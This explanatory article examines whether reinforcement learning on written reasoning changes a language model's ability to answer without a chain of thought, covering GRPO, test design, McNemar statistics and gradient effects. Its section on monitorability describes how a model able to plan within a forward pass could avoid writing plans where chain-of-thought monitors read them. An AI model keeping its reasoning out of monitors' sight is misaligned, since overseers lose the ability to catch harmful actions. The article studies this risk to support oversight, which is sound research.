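# How reinforcement learning on written reasoning could change what a language model can answer without it

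## What a single-pass answer is and what reasoning training rewards

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They let the model attempt problems, check its final answers, and adjust the network so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. The resulting models are called reasoning models. The same network can still answer immediately, without writing any steps, but it never practices this during the training, and it is not obvious how the training affects that ability.

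A model asked "What is 23 × 7 − 48?" may reply "113" straight away, or it may write "161, then 113", giving the product before the final answer. The "161" is a chain of thought, the text a model writes as working before it gives its answer. Whether such text counts as reasoning is still in dispute, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts, but using the term doesn't imply a view on that. A single-pass answer, or direct answer, begins on the first token after the question and has no written working anywhere.

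### Tokens, layers and passes

The network takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or single characters. To produce a token, it passes all the text so far, including the question, through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, and the top of the stack gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A forward pass is one of these runs, from the input to the prediction of the next token.

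Within a layer, the network handles thousands of numbers in parallel, but the layers run in sequence, so layer 20 cannot start until layer 19 has finished. Nearly all leading models use the transformer design, in which the number of layers stays the same however hard the question is. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how many elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, may have to happen one after another in a single pass of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,322 plus 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the text's length in tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. At the longest text the model can take, the bound is 11,662. This leaves less room for working through a school arithmetic problem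 than the total suggests, because much of the count comes from adding up long rows of numbers inside each layer, and the model may not have learned to use every step.

To answer "113" at once, the network has to do the whole calculation inside that stack, without writing down any intermediate steps. It might form something like 161 in its middle layers and subtract 48 in later ones. Or it might estimate the size of the result and work out the last digit separately (3 × 7 ends in 1, and 11 − 8 is 3).

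Some models represent 113 as one token and others as three. With three tokens, the answer takes three forward passes, and each pass can read the digits already written. "Single-pass" therefore means that the model produces the first token of the answer in one pass, with no written working before it. The extra passes probably help little when the answer is a short number. They can help more in a long answer such as "The result, being 161 less 48, is 113", which effectively contains a chain of thought.

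Writing "161" first gives the network more steps to work with, because the token goes back in at the first layer and the next pass can use it in every layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes producing T tokens as T passes in sequence, each building on the ones before, whereas a longer question only gives the network more to process in parallel. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T (a network of about T simple logic gates) can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only a much narrower class of problems, and this limit also affects how far training could compress written steps.

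The answer that follows a chain still comes from ordinary forward passes. When the network produces "113" after "161, then", the product is already in the text, so the pass only has to subtract. He et al. prove a general version of this: once the chain ends, one pass is enough to produce the answer from the question and the chain. Answering directly and answering after a chain are therefore the same operation on different inputs, and it would not be very surprising if training on one affected the other.

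In some newer designs, the number of serial steps per pass can vary. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it emits a token, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares looped models called Ouro at different numbers of loops. According to the TechCrunch story in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model reportedly makes limited use of a related technique, "recurrent depth". One pass through such a model can include more serial steps, so if it is better than its predecessor at answering without written reasoning, the improvement may be due entirely to the architecture rather than to reinforcement learning.

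How much a model can do without writing matters most to the people who oversee it by reading what it writes. Developers increasingly run models as agents that act on their own for long periods. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from OpenAI, reports that reading an agent's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a common safeguard in which a second language model reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, so that harmful actions can be stopped in time. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a model may write down its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise, or merely because it tends to. Necessity is the firmer ground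 for relying on the chain, since a tendency can change, but fewer tasks require written reasoning as single-pass ability grows. A model that can form a plan within a forward pass need not write it down where a monitor could read it. Korbak and colleagues therefore call for tests of how well models reason without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses that ability as one of two proxies for how far a chain of thought can be monitored. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

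### Why switching thinking off is not enough

Companies that sell reasoning models usually keep the chain of thought in a separate thinking block, and many offer a thinking-off mode that skips the block. In this mode, the model may still write steps in its reply. For example, it may answer the running example with "First, 23 × 7 = 161. Subtracting 48 gives 113." The reply then contains a chain of thought, so a score collected this way still measures written reasoning.

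A different mistake is to assume that an answer was single-pass because no reasoning is visible. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI systems in use, lists what vendors had documented as of May 2026. Some Anthropic models omitted the thinking text from the customer's response by default, and OpenAI returned summaries instead of the raw reasoning. In both cases the model may have written a lot of reasoning that the customer never sees. Anthropic also had an adaptive mode, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. An answer of "113" with nothing visible before it could have come from any of these arrangements. It counts as a single-pass answer only if the first token the model generated after the question belongs to the answer.

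### The training loop

Reasoning RL is reinforcement learning in which a model writes a chain of thought and earns a reward for a correct final answer. A widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), also used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

A round starts with one question. The model produces a group of complete outputs for it, each a chain followed by an answer, and because sampling involves chance the outputs differ. A checker then compares each final answer with the known one. In the form that *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) sets out, the reward is 1 if an automatic check passes and 0 if it fails; DeepSeek's original experiments used a second trained network to give the scores. Next comes the advantage, which measures how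 an output did against the rest of its own group:

*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the running example.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 161, then 113 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 23 × 7 = 161, and 161 − 48 = 113 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 140 + 21 = 161, then 113 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 151, then 103 | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct output gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.433, and the wrong one gets −0.75 ÷ 0.433. The single failure therefore counts three times as much as each success. A single success among three failures would also count three times as much as each of them.

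The last step changes the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *COPO* (2025) summarises the rule as making outputs that scored above the group average more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO applies this token by token and gives every token in an output the same advantage. In the first output, the update makes both "161" and "then" more likely. In the fourth, it correctly makes "151" less likely but does the same to "then", which isn't an error. It takes many samples for the updates to single out the bad multiplication. To keep each change small, the method stops rewarding a shift in a token's probability once the shift passes a set ratio, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

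If all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no learning signal. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) starts from this loss of signal among similar samples and looks for ways to add variety. A strong model would get 23 × 7 − 48 right on every attempt and learn nothing from it, so useful training problems have to be ones the model sometimes gets wrong.

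The reward doesn't depend on the working, so an output that read "151, then 113" would earn full marks. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the network's internal activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a highly rewarded answer.

Nor does the loop ever sample or score a direct answer. This follows from what the update acts on, which is the probability of each token *given the question and all the tokens before it in that output*. When "113" turns up at the end of the first output in the table, training raises

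*P(113 | question, "161, then")*

whereas a single-pass answer depends on

*P(113 | question)*.

No output in the group starts with 113, so training neither rewards nor penalizes the second quantity. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions in chain-of-thought format for this stage and sampled 64 outputs for each. With a chain of thought, the finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These scores don't measure how well the model would have done by answering immediately. A developer can also add a training stage that does reward immediate answers, so differences in direct answering between released models might come from that stage.

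### Four hypotheses

The update changes the same weights that determine *P(113 | question)*. It could therefore improve or worsen direct answers, even though nobody trained for either effect.

According to the sharpening hypothesis, reasoning RL strengthens circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a computation) that the model also uses to answer directly. Producing 161 correctly in thousands of chains would make the network better at multiplying, including when it has to give 113 immediately.

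Under the stronger amortisation hypothesis, training compresses steps the model once wrote out into computation inside the forward pass. A network that once had to write "161" before it could answer 113 would instead compute 161 in its layers and answer 113 directly.

The pessimistic possibility is atrophy, in which the model gets worse at answering directly because it never practises answering without written steps during training. Updates that improve written reasoning would gradually disrupt whatever computation used to produce 113 from the question in a single pass.

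The no-effect hypothesis is that reasoning RL leaves single-pass ability about the same as it was after pretraining, the earlier stage in which the network learns to predict ordinary text. The model would get better at using written reasoning, but its chance of producing 113 without it would stay about the same.

More than one of these can be true of the same model. Training might improve its multiplication while a skill absent from the training questions gets worse, and an average over both could show no change.

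## How to measure the skill before and after training

The four hypotheses differ on how reasoning RL changes the probability that a model answers correctly without writing anything first. Measuring this change requires checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after the RL, and a test applied to both in the same way. It is hard to be sure that a difference in score comes from the skill, because ordinary changes in how a model replies can move the score by more than the effect under study.

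### Choosing the questions

A question is useful only if the model can sometimes answer it without writing out its reasoning. In a study by He and colleagues, four models from Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, had to follow an object through a series of rotations and name its final orientation out of 60 possibilities. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, and guessing gives 1.7%. A test this hard cannot detect a loss of skill, and sums as easy as 7 + 5 cannot detect a gain. A set of questions on which the earlier checkpoint scores around 30% to 50% can show either.

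It is safer to select questions by a difficulty rating, or by a third model's results, than to use the ones the earlier checkpoint got wrong. Some of those will be near misses, and almost any change to the weights will lead the model to answer a few of them correctly, so the later checkpoint will seem to have improved.

Public contest problems are a poor source of test questions because a model may have memorised the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of the problems in MATH and in past papers of two American school competitions, AIME and AMC, without writing any steps. It probably had memorised many of them, since it did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, and a model that was working the answers out would do worse on the hard ones. Reasoning RL can add to this memorisation, since a model that has ended hundreds of chains of reasoning with the answer to a training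 question may come to recall it.

For their RL runs, He and colleagues removed every training problem that shared a sequence of words with the test sets. Someone who doesn't control the training data can instead write new questions from a template, for example by changing 23 × 7 − 48 to 26 × 8 − 57, so that a model can't answer by recalling 113 from training.

### Making the answer come first

He and colleagues also describe a way to force an immediate answer from an open model. They overwrite the contents of the thinking block or leave it empty, close it, and add the start of a final-answer line, stopping where the answer belongs. The model then continues for at most 64 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. A penalty on the marker that opens a thinking block stops the model from starting another.

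After such a prefix, the easiest continuation is "113", but 64 tokens is also enough for "161 − 48 = 113", which contains a step. The tester therefore has to check every reply and reject any that contains more than the answer. Rejected replies should count as failures, and the tester should report how many there were for each checkpoint. If the tester dropped them instead, the two checkpoints would be scored on different questions.

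The tester has less control over a closed model. Some services let the user write the beginning of the model's reply, so that it has to continue from "Answer:". On others, the tester can only put "Answer:" at the end of the prompt as a request, and the model may not comply. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, which also asks for a single entity, as concise as possible.

### What a thinking-off score measures

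In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a method they called NoThinking. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its reasoning model R1. They wrote one sentence in its thinking block to say that the thinking was over, closed the block and let the model continue writing. This experiment is easy to mistake for a test of single-pass answers.

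One problem in the NoThinking experiments is to find xy given log_x(y^x) = 10 and log_y(x^(4y)) = 10. The model was prompted to write the answer directly, without any thinking process, but its 373-token reply still applied the power rule to each equation, used the fact that the two logarithms are reciprocals, and arrived at 25. With thinking on, it took 6,099 tokens to reach the same answer. Across all the benchmarks, NoThinking used between 2.0 and 5.1 times fewer tokens, but its responses still contained a lot of written working.

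This suited Ma and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the long search inside the thinking block is worth the tokens it uses. With a limit of about 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on the AMC 2023 under NoThinking and 28.9% with thinking, though neither figure is a single-pass score.

Confusing an empty thinking block with a forced answer can cause a very large error. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced an empty thinking block on a much smaller relative of the same model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 65.5% on MATH, slightly above the 64.9% it got with its reasoning. He et al. tested that model and three larger ones on 500 MATH problems, but forced each model to give its answer immediately. The four scored between 13% and 33%, with the largest scoring highest. The small model could hardly have solved two thirds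 of MATH without written steps, so it most likely wrote them after the empty block.

Reasoning models often write out their reasoning even when thinking mode is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, used another language model to check for written reasoning in replies that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off. It found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies on each benchmark. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B averaged about 4,060 tokens per reply with thinking off. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models often keep reasoning after being explicitly told to skip to the answer.

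The amount of leaked reasoning changes with training, so it doesn't cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied RL to Qwen3-8B in thinking-off mode and tested it, still in that mode, on 90 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but the average reply also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. They then identified the small part of the network's activations that separates its two modes. When they reset that part to the original model's values during generation, three quarters of the improvement disappeared.

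In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) similarly audited nine checkpoints from three models and three training methods, and attributed 42% to 79% of each gain to reactivated thinking behaviour. The rest of each gain isn't evidence of better single-pass answers either, because the models were still writing out solutions.

Liu and Honavar also count reasoning markers per token generated, which is an easy way to flag possible leaked reasoning. But this count would miss "161, then 113", so a tester still has to require that the reply contain only the answer.

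### Unfamiliar formats

Forcing the answer solves that problem but can create another, because a model may do badly on a prompt unlike anything in its training. Developers usually add a thinking-off mode by fine-tuning on a mixture of replies with and without thinking. According to Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 went through this stage after it had learned to reason. A checkpoint from before such a stage may never have been trained on an empty thinking block, and its forced answers could be poor for that reason alone.

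He and colleagues' results show how much the contents of the reasoning block can matter. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and forced two checkpoints to answer the 500 MATH problems with four different substitutes for the written reasoning.

| In the thinking block | After 45 steps | After 255 steps | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.4% | 27.4% | −3.0 |
| The question, repeated | 29.6% | 26.8% | −2.8 |
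| Neutral filler | 26.6% | 18.8% | −7.8 |
| Random tokens | 24.4% | 15.7% | −8.7 |

The score falls in every row, but it falls almost three times as far with filler or random tokens as with an empty block. Much of the larger drop probably comes from the model's growing sensitivity to strange text in the block. In two other runs, one rewarded only for format and one rewarded at random, later checkpoints scored 1% and 2% whatever the block contained, even the model's own full chain, so those scores can't be measuring single-pass arithmetic. He and colleagues left both checkpoints out of their main comparison.

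Including ten example questions in the prompt, each followed by a bare answer, reduces the problem by showing the model what kind of reply to give. The tester should use the same ten in the same order at every checkpoint, since different examples can also shift the score. It also helps to run the test in two or three formats and check whether the score changes in the same direction and by about the same amount in each.

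Scores near zero are especially suspect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 model could label short film reviews as positive or negative. The model scored 79% when told to reason and 3% when told to answer with one word. Three stricter wordings of the one-word instruction each gave 0%, and the paper concluded that the model cannot answer correctly without its written steps. But random guessing would score about 50% on this task. To score 0%, a model must either pick the wrong label every time, which takes as much skill as picking the right one, or give replies that the scoring doesn't recognise as labels. The second is much more likely. Counting unrecognised replies separately would have shown which of the two happened.

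Learning the expected answer format can also raise a model's score. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with RL on trivia questions. They scored it by exact match and by a looser measure, in which a second model extracts the answer from the reply before it is compared. Exact match rose 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%, while the looser score rose 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. The reward for an exact match was twice the reward for a reply that merely contained the answer, so much of the larger gain came from learning to phrase answers in the form that exact match requires. The model reasoned before answering in this test, but learning the format can also raise scores on direct answers.

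### Scoring the probability as well

The probability of the correct answer can show improvement that accuracy misses, because accuracy records only whether the model's top answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is 113. The earlier checkpoint gives it a probability of 0.10 and the later one 0.35, but both give 103 a probability of 0.40 and rank it first. Accuracy doesn't change, even though the later checkpoint is much closer to answering correctly. If the model writes 113 as three tokens, the tester multiplies their conditional probabilities, then multiplies by the probability that the answer ends there, to exclude longer answers such as 1130.

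*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on a forecasting model called EF-32B, keeping the answer's position fixed and changing only the contents of the thinking block. On 67% of test questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. Reasoning mainly moved probability towards the candidate that was already leading, and accuracy rose only a little. Training could have a similar effect on direct answers, in which case the two measures would disagree. A rise in probability on questions the model already gets right shows that it is more confident, not that it can answer more questions.

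Even a forced answer may not reveal everything the model has computed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares forced answers with probes, small classifiers trained to read the answer from a model's internal activations. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, probes did better than forced answers for distilled R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the models with 14 and 32 billion, the two methods did about equally well early in the chain. But a probe is trained separately, so it can pick up information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

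### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Apart from any format problems, a plain direct prompt also underestimates some models because they answer more accurately when the prompt contains extra text. In December 2025, a test on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests, compared direct answers with and without such text. Each prompt included ten worked examples, and for Anthropic's models the reply began with "Answer:". Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. When the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the question, it got 51%, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million tries. Stating the problem five times worked equally well.

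The counting contains no useful information, and other padding had nearly the same effect. Rows of dots gave 50% and dummy Latin text gave 51%. Telling the model that the numbers were there to make it forget the problem didn't remove the gain, so the model was probably not treating them as a hint to try harder. The earliest model with a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Weaker models generally gained more from repetition than from filler, and very long filler often lowered scores.

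These still count as single-pass answers, because the tester fixes the extra text in advance and the model doesn't write out any reasoning. The extra tokens probably help by giving the network more positions where it can compute intermediate results in parallel, though they add no layers.

A model's score when it answers directly, with the question stated once, is a lower bound on what it can do in a single pass. RL could therefore improve a model's use of a short prompt without raising the best score it can reach with repeats. Testing both checkpoints with the question stated once and with several repeats would help detect this, with the number of repeats chosen on a separate set of questions. The repeats belong in the prompt because, in He and colleagues' tests, filler inside the thinking block usually did worse than an empty block.

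### The recovery test

Even with these precautions, the cause of a falling score can be unclear. The model may have become worse at answering directly through lack of practice, or the skill may still be in the weights and the prompt may not bring it out. A small amount of fine-tuning can usually reveal the second case, an access failure.

The tester takes a few hundred questions that are not in the test set, pairs each with its answer alone, without reasoning, and trains both checkpoints on them with identical settings. The training lowers −log P(answer | question), so it only rewards giving the right answer immediately after the question. Ma and Hewitt used this training as a baseline for trivia questions, with stock text in place of the reasoning. In a recovery test, the tester scores both checkpoints every few dozen steps and tracks the difference between their scores.

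Suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 30% and the later one 22%. If training each on 300 examples raises the scores to 34% and 33%, the gap was mostly a failure to access the skill, because 300 examples are enough to teach a way of replying but unlikely to rebuild a lost ability to multiply. If the scores reach 34% and 26% instead, the later checkpoint has probably lost some of that ability. The test also works when the later checkpoint starts ahead. If the earlier one catches up after the same training, RL mainly made an existing skill easier to access.

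A damaged skill might also come back quickly because most of its circuit is intact. To check for this, the tester can repeat the procedure with training questions that don't use the skill, such as questions about capital cities, and test on arithmetic as before. If the gap still closes, the examples must have taught the model only to answer immediately, since they contained no arithmetic. The earlier checkpoint has to go through the same training each time, because fine-tuning on direct answers may raise any model's score.

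### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose 1,000 questions have passed all these checks and accuracy has risen from 30% to 33%. Because both checkpoints answered the same questions, their results can be paired in a table.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 240 | 60 |
| **Wrong before training** | 90 | 610 |

The 850 questions with the same result both times say nothing about whether training helped. The evidence is in the other 150, of which 90 are newly right and 60 newly wrong. If training had made no difference, each of these would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and the split would have been close to 75 and 75. McNemar's test, which Ma and Hewitt use for their own before-and-after comparison, measures how far the split is from even:

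*(90 − 60)² ÷ (90 + 60) = 900 ÷ 150 = 6.0*

If the skill had not changed, a value at least this large would come up about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). The 3-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, p would be about 0.15 and the same gain would look like random variation.

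The number of questions that switched between right and wrong matters as much as the difference in accuracy. With 200 newly right and 170 newly wrong, the gain would still be 3 points, but the statistic would be 2.4 and p about 0.12. In He and colleagues' empty-block test, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.4%. They list 2,000 answers per checkpoint, four for each of 500 problems, but with an empty block and no sampling the four are identical, so the drop is a net loss of 15 questions out of 500. It is significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than 58 questions switched in either direction, which can't be checked because they recorded only totals, not individual answers.

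McNemar's test accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. RL runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different weights, so a result from one pair of checkpoints applies only to that run. To draw conclusions about reasoning RL in general, a tester would need to repeat the comparison over several runs.

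## How an update to written reasoning can reach the direct answer

A before-and-after test can show that direct answers changed, but not how. Training that never samples direct answers can change them only by changing weights that also produce them. If a model were instead a table that stored a separate probability for each reply to each prompt, making "161, then 113" more likely after one prompt would not affect the replies to any other. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used GRPO to train such a table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each, and tracked a property of the replies that the reward ignored. The property became more common when replies that had it tended to get higher rewards, and it could not change if no reply had it.

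A language model uses the same weights to produce every token in every context, so an update that makes a chain of reasoning more likely also shifts the probability of an answer to a direct prompt. The shift can be small or large, and in either direction.

### The first-order effect

Let D be the log-probability of the right answer under the direct prompt. In the running example,

*D = log P(113 | question, "Answer:")*

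A rise of 0.1 in D multiplies the probability by about 1.1. The gradient of D, written ∇D, is a list that gives, for each weight in the network, the rate at which D rises as that weight increases.

Reasoning RL changes the weights, θ, by approximately

*Δθ = η Σ A ∇log π*

Here π is the probability the model gave to a token it sampled, given the question and the text before that token, and ∇log π is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. A is the advantage of the output that contains the token. The sum runs over every token in every sampled chain, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size.

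If the step is small enough, the change in D is each weight's movement times D's sensitivity to that weight, added up over all the weights:

*ΔD ≈ η ⟨∇D, Σ A ∇log π⟩*

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. In a network with only three weights, ∇D might be (2, 1, 0) and the sum over the chains (3, −1, 5). The inner product is then 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. With η at 0.01, D rises by 0.05, and a 12% chance of answering 113 becomes about 12.6%. The third weight changes the most, but the direct answer doesn't depend on it.

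The changes that make successful chains more likely make the right direct answer more likely when the inner product is positive, and less likely when it is negative. The inner product can be zero because chains and direct answers depend on different weights, or because they share weights and the gains and losses cancel. The sign can differ between questions.

Since the update is a sum, each token contributes separately to ΔD, by η times A times the inner product of ∇D with that token's gradient. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the same product of two token gradients to approximate the effect of a small amount of fine-tuning. It also reports that the layers with the most weights usually influence the result most. In the running example, the "161" in a correct chain probably has a sizeable positive product with the direct answer, if the network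 multiplies the same way in both cases. The word "then" probably has a product near zero. The subtraction in the failed attempt, "151, then 103", is correct, since 151 − 48 is 103, but every token in that attempt has a negative advantage, so the update discourages a subtraction that the direct answer may also need.

The formula holds for one small step. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes runs of thousands of batches or more, with an update after each, and the gradients change over a run that long. Common optimisers also rescale the step for each weight, so the actual movement isn't exactly η times the sum. Someone with closely spaced checkpoints can avoid both problems by computing the inner product of ∇D with the actual change in weights between each checkpoint and the next, then adding up the results over the run.

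### Why the final answer token teaches little

In most chains, the "113" at the end receives almost no gradient, even though it is the same token as the direct answer and so might seem the most likely place for learning to carry over from written reasoning to direct answering.

The network gives each possible next token a score called a logit, z, and turns the logits into probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

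Taking the logarithm for the right token gives its own logit minus the log of the sum. The derivative of that with respect to its own logit is

*1 − p*

and with respect to each rival's logit it is minus the rival's probability. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p as well, so as p approaches 1 the whole push shrinks towards zero.

Once "161, then" is in the text, the model may give 113 a probability of 0.99. With the advantage of 0.58 from the earlier table, the push on the logit for 113 is 0.58 × (1 − 0.99), or about 0.006. If the model gave "161" a probability of 0.75 when it wrote that number, the push there was 0.58 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.145, which is 25 times as large. Training then multiplies each push by the sensitivity of the logits to each weight, so a push that starts near zero usually stays small. The failed attempt also does little harm to the subtraction, because the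 model is nearly certain of 103 after "151, then" and the negative advantage is multiplied by a number close to zero.

Even a larger update on the final token would train only the subtraction. So if RL improves the direct answer to 23 × 7 − 48, most of the gain probably comes from updates on earlier tokens.

The final token can matter more when the written reasoning leaves the answer open. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied language models that search for documents before answering. Each test run assigned each of four roles, including reasoning and extracting the final answer, to either the trained agent or its untrained predecessor. Comparing scores across the 16 possible assignments showed how much each role contributed to the gain from RL, which was as high as 32 percentage points. Answer extraction accounted for more of the gain, and reasoning for less, in larger models and in those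 whose answers were already well formatted. A page of search results can contain several plausible names, so the model may still be unsure when it starts to answer. But this method compares whole roles, so it can't rule out that gradients from tokens elsewhere in the output improved extraction.

### The tokens that carry most of the learning

The factor 1 − p suggests that training acts mainly where the model was uncertain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested this by measuring the entropy of each token in a chain:

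*H = −Σ p log p*

The sum covers every token the model could have written at that point. The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. Of the more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672.

The uncertain tokens tended to be words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The most predictable ones were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

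Wang and colleagues then ran RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as training on every token. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME. Training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. Ordinary RL also mostly preserved which positions had high entropy. After 1,360 steps on a 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions in the top 20% were the same as before training.

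This makes it plausible that reasoning RL leaves direct answers unchanged. A better choice between "wait" and "thus" affects what the model writes next, but a model that must answer immediately does not make that choice. If most of the learning consists of improving such choices, the inner product with ∇D could be close to zero, as the no-effect hypothesis requires.

But the evidence for that is indirect, because Wang and colleagues scored the models on written reasoning and did not test direct answers. Choosing well between "wait" and "thus" may also require the network to detect an error internally, and a gradient that improves this detection could help it answer directly too. Arithmetic tokens are not always predictable, either. If the model gives "161" a probability of 75% and "151" a probability of 25%, the entropy is 0.56, just under the 0.672 cut-off. Training on only the top fifth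 of tokens would probably skip this one, but ordinary RL would make a substantial update on it.

### What a drift penalty protects

GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model might seem to protect skills that the training doesn't practise. Whether it does depends on where it compares the two models. For each token in a sampled output, a simple version of the penalty is

*β × [log π(token | question, text so far) − log π_ref(token | question, text so far)]*

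where π_ref is the reference copy's probability and β sets the strength. The average over the samples is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

The samples contain contexts such as the question followed by "161, then", but not the question followed by a forced "Answer:". If the chance of 113 under the direct prompt fell from 12% to 8% while the chain probabilities stayed the same, the penalty wouldn't change. The penalty can still help indirectly, because keeping the chains close to their old probabilities rules out many large changes to weights that direct answers also use. How much it helps depends on how much the weights used for chains and direct answers overlap, which is the open question here.

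Some training methods, including DAPO, have no such penalty. A developer who wanted to preserve direct answers could also compute the penalty on a set of prompts that force the model to answer directly, which would discourage drift in those answers.

### One bit per attempt

A typical chain of reasoning contains thousands of tokens, but its reward only indicates whether the answer was right. Thinking Machines argue that each attempt therefore gives the model about one bit of information to learn from, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely.

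The reasoning starts from the form of the update for a single attempt, which is

*G = A × S*

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole chain. Given the model's current weights, S depends only on what the model wrote. Anything that G reveals about which outputs earn a reward must therefore come through A. If A can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, and with two values that is one bit. It carries less when the result is predictable. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts gets about 0.81 bits from each, and one that always succeeds or always fails gets none.

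A run on the MATH problems, with about 10,000 questions and 32 attempts at each, would provide at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by RL without first showing it worked examples, made about 5.3 million attempts. These would provide at most 5.3 million bits, which would fit in a 0.7-megabyte file. Longer tasks provide even less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers pass-or-fail tasks that take more than a million tokens, where the model would receive less than one bit per million tokens.

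Thinking Machines used the argument to predict that RL would need very little capacity, and their experiments agreed. They froze the original weights and trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which in its smallest form had about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion. On school and competition mathematics it reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. (How many weights move when none are frozen is a separate matter.)

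The bound limits how much new information the model can learn from the rewards. A table of all products of two four-digit numbers would take about a billion bits, so 5 million verdicts could not have supplied it. A table for two-digit numbers needs only about 50,000 bits, which is within the bound for even the smaller run. A general method for multiplying is far shorter than either table, and the model may have learned most of it in pretraining.

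The bound doesn't limit how much behaviour changes. S can be a very large vector, and one bit determines whether the weights move along it or against it. A few thousand such updates could make the model write out its steps on every question, or change how it uses knowledge it already had. If the model can work out in writing that 23 × 7 is 161, learning to do so internally doesn't require rewards that contain the answer. The bound is therefore compatible with both sharpening and amortisation.

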